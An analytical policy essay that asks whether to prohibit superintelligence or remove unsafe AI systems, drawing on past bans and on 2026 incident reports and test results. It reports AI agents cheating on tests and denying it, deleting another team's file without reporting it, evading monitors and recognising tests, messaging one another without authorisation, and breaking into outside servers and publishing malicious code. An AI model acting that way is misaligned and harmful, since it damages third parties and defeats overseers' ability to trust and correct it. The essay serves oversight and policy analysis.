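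The cases also differ from superintelligence, which does not yet exist. CFCs, asbestos, reactors, supersonic aircraft and biological weapons all existed by the time governments acted, and researchers could study them directly. Britain's ban on human reproductive cloning might be a better precedent in this respect, because Parliament passed it before anyone was known to have cloned a person.

### Does superintelligence meet the conditions?

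The harm from superintelligence may be inseparable from its use. People want it because it could plan and solve problems better than they can, but those abilities could also let it outwit its supervisors. Isolating it would reduce the danger but also remove much of the benefit, because people would eventually want to act on its advice. With assistance games, Stuart Russell tries to separate the two by designing a highly capable system that has a reason to accept correction. Nobody knows yet whether this would work for superintelligence. The situation is roughly like that of sonic booms in 1973, when nobody could set a safe limit but engineers had some hope of finding one. This favors a ban that researchers can end by solving the problem over a permanent one.

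Detecting violations would be the weakest part of a ban on superintelligence. Inspectors could track large clusters of AI chips more easily than a hidden germ laboratory, but they could not detect research on algorithms by sampling the air, as scientists can with CFCs. The ban would also have to catch violators much more reliably than the Montreal Protocol does. The factories that illegally released CFC-11 for several years delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, whereas a single secret project that built an uncontrollable system could cause the entire disaster. A treaty that stopped 97% of violations might therefore still fail to prevent extinction, but it could be worth having if it delayed the last few projects long enough for safety research to catch up.

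### Could narrower AI be the substitute?

Some supporters of a ban argue that AI systems built for particular jobs could provide most of AI's promised benefits. Their best example is probably AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence but cannot write an email or break into a computer. Determining one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold's developers have published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of them shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

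AlphaFold had unusual advantages, however. Biologists had already determined well over 100,000 protein shapes by experiment, which gave the program examples to learn from, and they could check its answers the same way. Many useful jobs have neither a large set of correct answers nor a clear test of success. Running a clinical trial, for example, involves recruiting patients, negotiating with hospitals and noticing unexpected problems. A company could try to combine dozens of narrow tools under a program that chose which to use and when, but the more jobs that program could manage, the more it would resemble a general-purpose agent.

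Narrow tools, such as the drug-discovery program that designed thousands of poisons, can also be dangerous, so a ban on superintelligence would not remove the need for safety standards on smaller systems. But a program that designs molecules cannot carry out a plan to use them, so a locked laboratory and checks on its users give much more protection than they would against a capable agent.

When Germany closed its reactors, much of the replacement power came from existing coal plants, while cleaner sources were still growing. This suggests that if governments banned superintelligence tomorrow, most customers would turn to the general-purpose models already on sale, not to narrow tools that developers had yet to build. Those models have broken into real organisations' computers. They would still be safer than an uncontrollable superintelligence, but a ban alone would not improve them. A government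 that wanted customers to use narrow tools instead would have to pay for some of them, much as the Montreal Protocol's members helped poorer countries to switch chemicals.

### Does present general-purpose AI meet them?

The case for eliminating today's general-purpose models is much weaker, because developers can prevent much of the harm and keep the models useful. They can run hacking tests without internet access, withhold passwords from an agent, or exclude detailed instructions for making pathogens from a model's training data. Kletz would have recognised these as ways to remove a hazard without closing the plant. These measures don't deal with every danger, since a model can sometimes infer information its developers left out, and many customers want agents to have broad access.

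Many current uses of these models also have few substitutes. A translator could go back to a specialised program without much loss, but a programmer who relies on an agent to write, test and repair software would lose a great deal. A ban would impose these losses at once on people who already depend on the technology.

Enforcement would be easy against the companies that host the leading models, as the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, but very difficult against people who had downloaded open-weight models. The American asbestos ban has a similar gap. It stops companies from importing and using more chrysotile, but Gelman points out that it leaves the asbestos already in old buildings unregulated. Building owners can seal it in or have it removed, whereas downloaded models could keep spreading.

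## Whether unsafe systems can be found and removed in time

Removing unsafe AI systems can fail even where the law allows it. The approach assumes that unsafe systems differ from safe ones, that inspectors can tell them apart, and that somebody can take the unsafe ones out of use before they do serious harm. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the first assumption better than the other two.

### How much models differ

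In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) describes this test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. It has 25 scenarios, and the testers repeat each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

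The table shows some of the 20 models tested.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

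Because leading models differ this much in how often they cheat, a regulator could withdraw the worst and let customers switch to something better. Developers also seem able to reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash models are Google's smaller ones, which may explain part of that gap.

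The scores do not fall into two distinct groups, so a regulator would have to choose a cut-off. Suppose it allowed cheating in at most 5% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The model would therefore stay on sale only if the regulator had to prove that it broke the limit, rather than Anthropic having to prove that it didn't.

A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. Gray Swan also found that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least, had a 2.9% chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, unless OpenAI closed the account first.

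Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and checked all 1,518 records individually. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so they passed by cheating in about 15% of runs. The strictest warning cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in 0.3% of records from a well-known hacking benchmark. NIST cautions that its figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

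The agents around an AI agent can affect its behaviour more than its instructions do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A regulator that tested only single agents before approving a model could therefore be quite wrong about how a large team would behave.

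The Gray Swan results are fairly strong evidence for removal when agents work alone, because they show real differences that developers can apparently reduce. The evidence is much weaker for large teams of agents, which a regulator would have to test as a whole.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to make a model safer by never teaching it something dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch after filtering out text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to teach them this knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after the main training had typically failed within a few dozen. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

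This is encouraging for open-weight models, because people who download one can switch off every safeguard outside the weights. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. They also had only 6.9 billion parameters, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. There is also no obvious way to filter out hacking, since the skills needed to break into a program overlap with those needed to repair one.

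Filtering moderately supports removal over prohibition. Developers can sometimes use it to separate a dangerous ability from useful ones, so a government may not need to forbid the whole model. Filtering provides little support for removal in the case of superintelligence, because the feared abilities are general, such as planning and persuasion.

### Models that recognise tests

Inspectors can act on differences between models only if they can detect those differences. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue cannot show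 how common such behaviour is, because it includes only misconduct that somebody noticed, but it does show that inspectors cannot rely on asking the model.

A more serious problem is that models increasingly show signs of knowing when someone is testing them. OpenAI's own report on GPT-6.2 Astra, examined in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found more such signs than in earlier models. In some tests Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra had the lowest cheating score, but these findings make its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private and uses ordinary tasks, which should help, but outsiders cannot be sure that Astra took them for real work.

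The UK institute faced the same difficulty when it investigated the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. Customers can count on the same good behaviour only if it comes from training.

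Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Testers had told the Claude models in the four break-ins that they were in a simulation. OpenAI's agents read a description of their test online and tried to work out how it was scored. Most already had the correct answer, but some kept attacking an outside company for days because they wrongly believed that the scoring program required more. A model that thinks its surroundings aren't real may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so test results can overstate the danger as well as understate it.

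Regulators can partly make up for unreliable tests by watching what systems do in ordinary use. That is good enough for a hiring tool or a coding assistant, so systems' ability to recognize tests is only a weak argument against a removal policy for ordinary systems. But if a system's first serious failure might be irreversible, the regulator would have to rely on earlier tests, and METR already doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Test recognition is therefore a fairly strong argument for prohibiting superintelligence until somebody has a better kind of evidence.

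### The breach of Hugging Face

Harm can also begin before an inspector has anything to approve or reject. The clearest example is the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) show that the company had many chances to stop them.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
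| 12 May | During training, an agent left the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation and removed the agents' access |
| 8 July | With evaluations running again, agents regained access to the internet |
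| 11 July | Agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert led staff to start stopping the evaluation |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They also got into some of OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products. A few agents refused to join in, and one wrote that the others' actions were "clearly unethical".

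The model mainly responsible for the breach was a research prototype. In a 28 July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the model and had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. A law that applied only at release would not have covered it. The incident also supports Korzekwa's argument that a developer cannot assume the public is safe while it is still testing a model.

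In some training runs, OpenAI's models earned rewards after exploiting faults in their surroundings, which probably taught them to do so more often. The behaviour was therefore developing before the evaluation that ended in the breach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) had proposed that regulators might eventually approve the largest training runs in advance, as they do some dangerous biological experiments. This would involve the regulator early enough. But as Belfield points out, people often learn what a model can do only after training it, so approval would have to depend mostly on how well the company could contain the resulting model.

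OpenAI could have prevented much of the harm with methods it already had. It was not monitoring its models' written reasoning during these evaluations. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, although this is easier to say after studying the incident closely. It also found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests. OpenAI now requires its more capable models to be monitored in evaluations where they can use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

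This is strong evidence against any removal policy that starts at release. It is only moderate evidence for prohibition, because a rule on testing could have required the missing monitors and a pause in late May. A supporter of prohibition could fairly reply that one of the best-funded AI companies ignored warnings for about six weeks, and that a more capable model might need only one such mistake. METR and the research group Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Ajeya Cotra of METR was alarmed by the incident but still called for standards, telling Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the way out required rules "that are enforced uniformly and fairly".

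### The outside systems that Claude models entered

*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic started looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It soon found three. One Claude model had got into a company's working database, another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, only while it was collecting records to share with METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible, and Anthropic had already released that model by the time it found the case.

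In all four cases, the company would probably have found out later if outsiders had not prompted it to look. This supports compulsory reporting and outside inspection, which are part of a policy of removing unsafe systems. The cases also give reason to doubt such a policy, because a regulator deciding in February whether to allow Opus 4.6 would not have known that the model had already broken into somebody's computers.

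Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A company can correct a misconfigured network quickly. The faults in the models are harder to correct, since Anthropic had described both in earlier reports but had not eliminated them. The security failure therefore favours removal quite strongly, while the persistence of the models' faults gives some support to delaying the development of more capable models.

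### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company can take a hosted model offline the same day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but nobody can recall published weights, because anyone who has them can copy them. The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. An official who watched someone delete one copy could not know whether there was another.

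Running a model also takes far less equipment than training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors could realistically watch the few places with enough chips for training, but to stop people using a published model, they would have to watch a huge number of small offices and laboratories.

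The best open models are months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The best American open model was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026) put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. If that gap holds, open models should match the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the July breach, by about February 2027. OpenAI also expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

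A government that withdraws a closed model because of its capabilities may gain only a few months before people can download something similar. Those months can be very useful if software companies spend them fixing the weaknesses that the model could exploit. The benefit lasts longer if the problem was a bad tendency, such as cheating, because the open model that catches up may not share it. In Gray Swan's results, however, all four open-weight models cheated more than the best closed ones.

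The difficulty of recalling published weights is very strong evidence that a government must act before a developer publishes dangerous ones. A licensing law could forbid publication and still allow a monitored, hosted service, so this difficulty does not show that the government must ban the technology. But either a licensing law or a ban would have to bind Chinese developers too, since they make the best open models.

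### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty on superintelligence, extends this argument to unreleased models. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), he asks whether governments could still stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to. He lists 15 developments that could prevent them and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

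| How hard it is to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new methods, including letting models work on a problem for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
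| Reversible | Ways of defeating the monitoring of chips; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

The most important claim for the choice between removal and prohibition is that a government could not verify that a company in a rival country had deleted a dangerous model, even if the company had done so honestly. Training normally leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and someone might have taken one before the inspectors arrived. Governments that distrust each other would then have to monitor how everyone's chips were being used, instead of only watching for large training runs. Barnett therefore concludes that preventing the training of such a model is much easier than containing it afterwards.

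More efficient training would make even prevention harder over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 powerful chips unmonitored. If a dangerous model took 10,000 of the same chips to train, a hidden cluster of 16 could train it in the same time only after efficiency improved 625-fold, which would take nearly six years at the slowest rate and about 19 months at the fastest. That range is too wide to plan around, which is part of Barnett's argument that nobody will recognize the last chance to act until it has passed.

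Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor how companies use chips, learn more about what models can do, and talk to China, but does not ask them to stop AI development now. These steps would keep that option open, which is valuable if governments expect to learn more. They would also help an ordinary safety regulator, who needs to know who is training what. But they have drawbacks. For example, Barnett would discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, which would leave universities and small companies more dependent on a few cloud providers.

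The argument also creates a problem for its own plan, which would let people keep using existing models. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly dangerous one. AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research with little supervision, so some current models may meet that definition or come close. If so, part of the window has already closed, and governments would need the intrusive monitoring that the plan was meant to avoid.

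*The Closing Window* makes a strong case for preparing to restrain AI and a fairly strong one for preventing the training of catastrophically dangerous models instead of removing them later. The case for prevention is much weaker for models that can do only limited harm, since a regulator can tolerate a few hidden copies of a biased hiring tool. Prevention also depends on identifying catastrophically dangerous models before developers train them, which Barnett admits nobody can yet do reliably.

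### Resilience instead of restraint

Other researchers accept that dangerous capabilities will spread but draw the opposite conclusion. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They would therefore put much more effort into resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm), which they call the most neglected defence. A resilient hospital, for instance, has backups it can restore in hours and staff who can work for a day without computers. These precautions help whether an attacker uses a closed model, an open one or no AI at all.

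Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics both wrongly assume that capability alone decides how AI affects society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. If people and organisations set the pace of change, governments will have more time to adapt than supporters of a ban believe.

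The Hugging Face breach gives this view some support. OpenAI's safeguards had failed, but OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's staff and agents had detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems. Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when the two companies made contact. It protected itself without knowing whose model was attacking it, and did so with the help of open models, which are hard to recall.

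Few organisations are as well prepared as a technology company that works with AI every day. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on American critical infrastructure (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), warns that operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves from its risks. A water company could take years to replace old control systems, whereas open models may gain the hacking abilities of today's closed ones in about seven months. Resilience would therefore work much better if governments also slowed the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.

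Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that fully automated AI research is not close. They asked leading agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that AI can shorten the time available for adaptation without fully replacing researchers.

Resilience is a fairly strong argument against prohibition for harms that people can recover from, such as fraud, break-ins and most cyberattacks. It also makes removal less urgent, because a faulty system does less damage before officials catch it. It does little to answer the main argument for banning superintelligence. A hospital can restore its records after an attack, but no backup would help if people permanently lost control of the systems they depended on, or if nobody was left to restore them.
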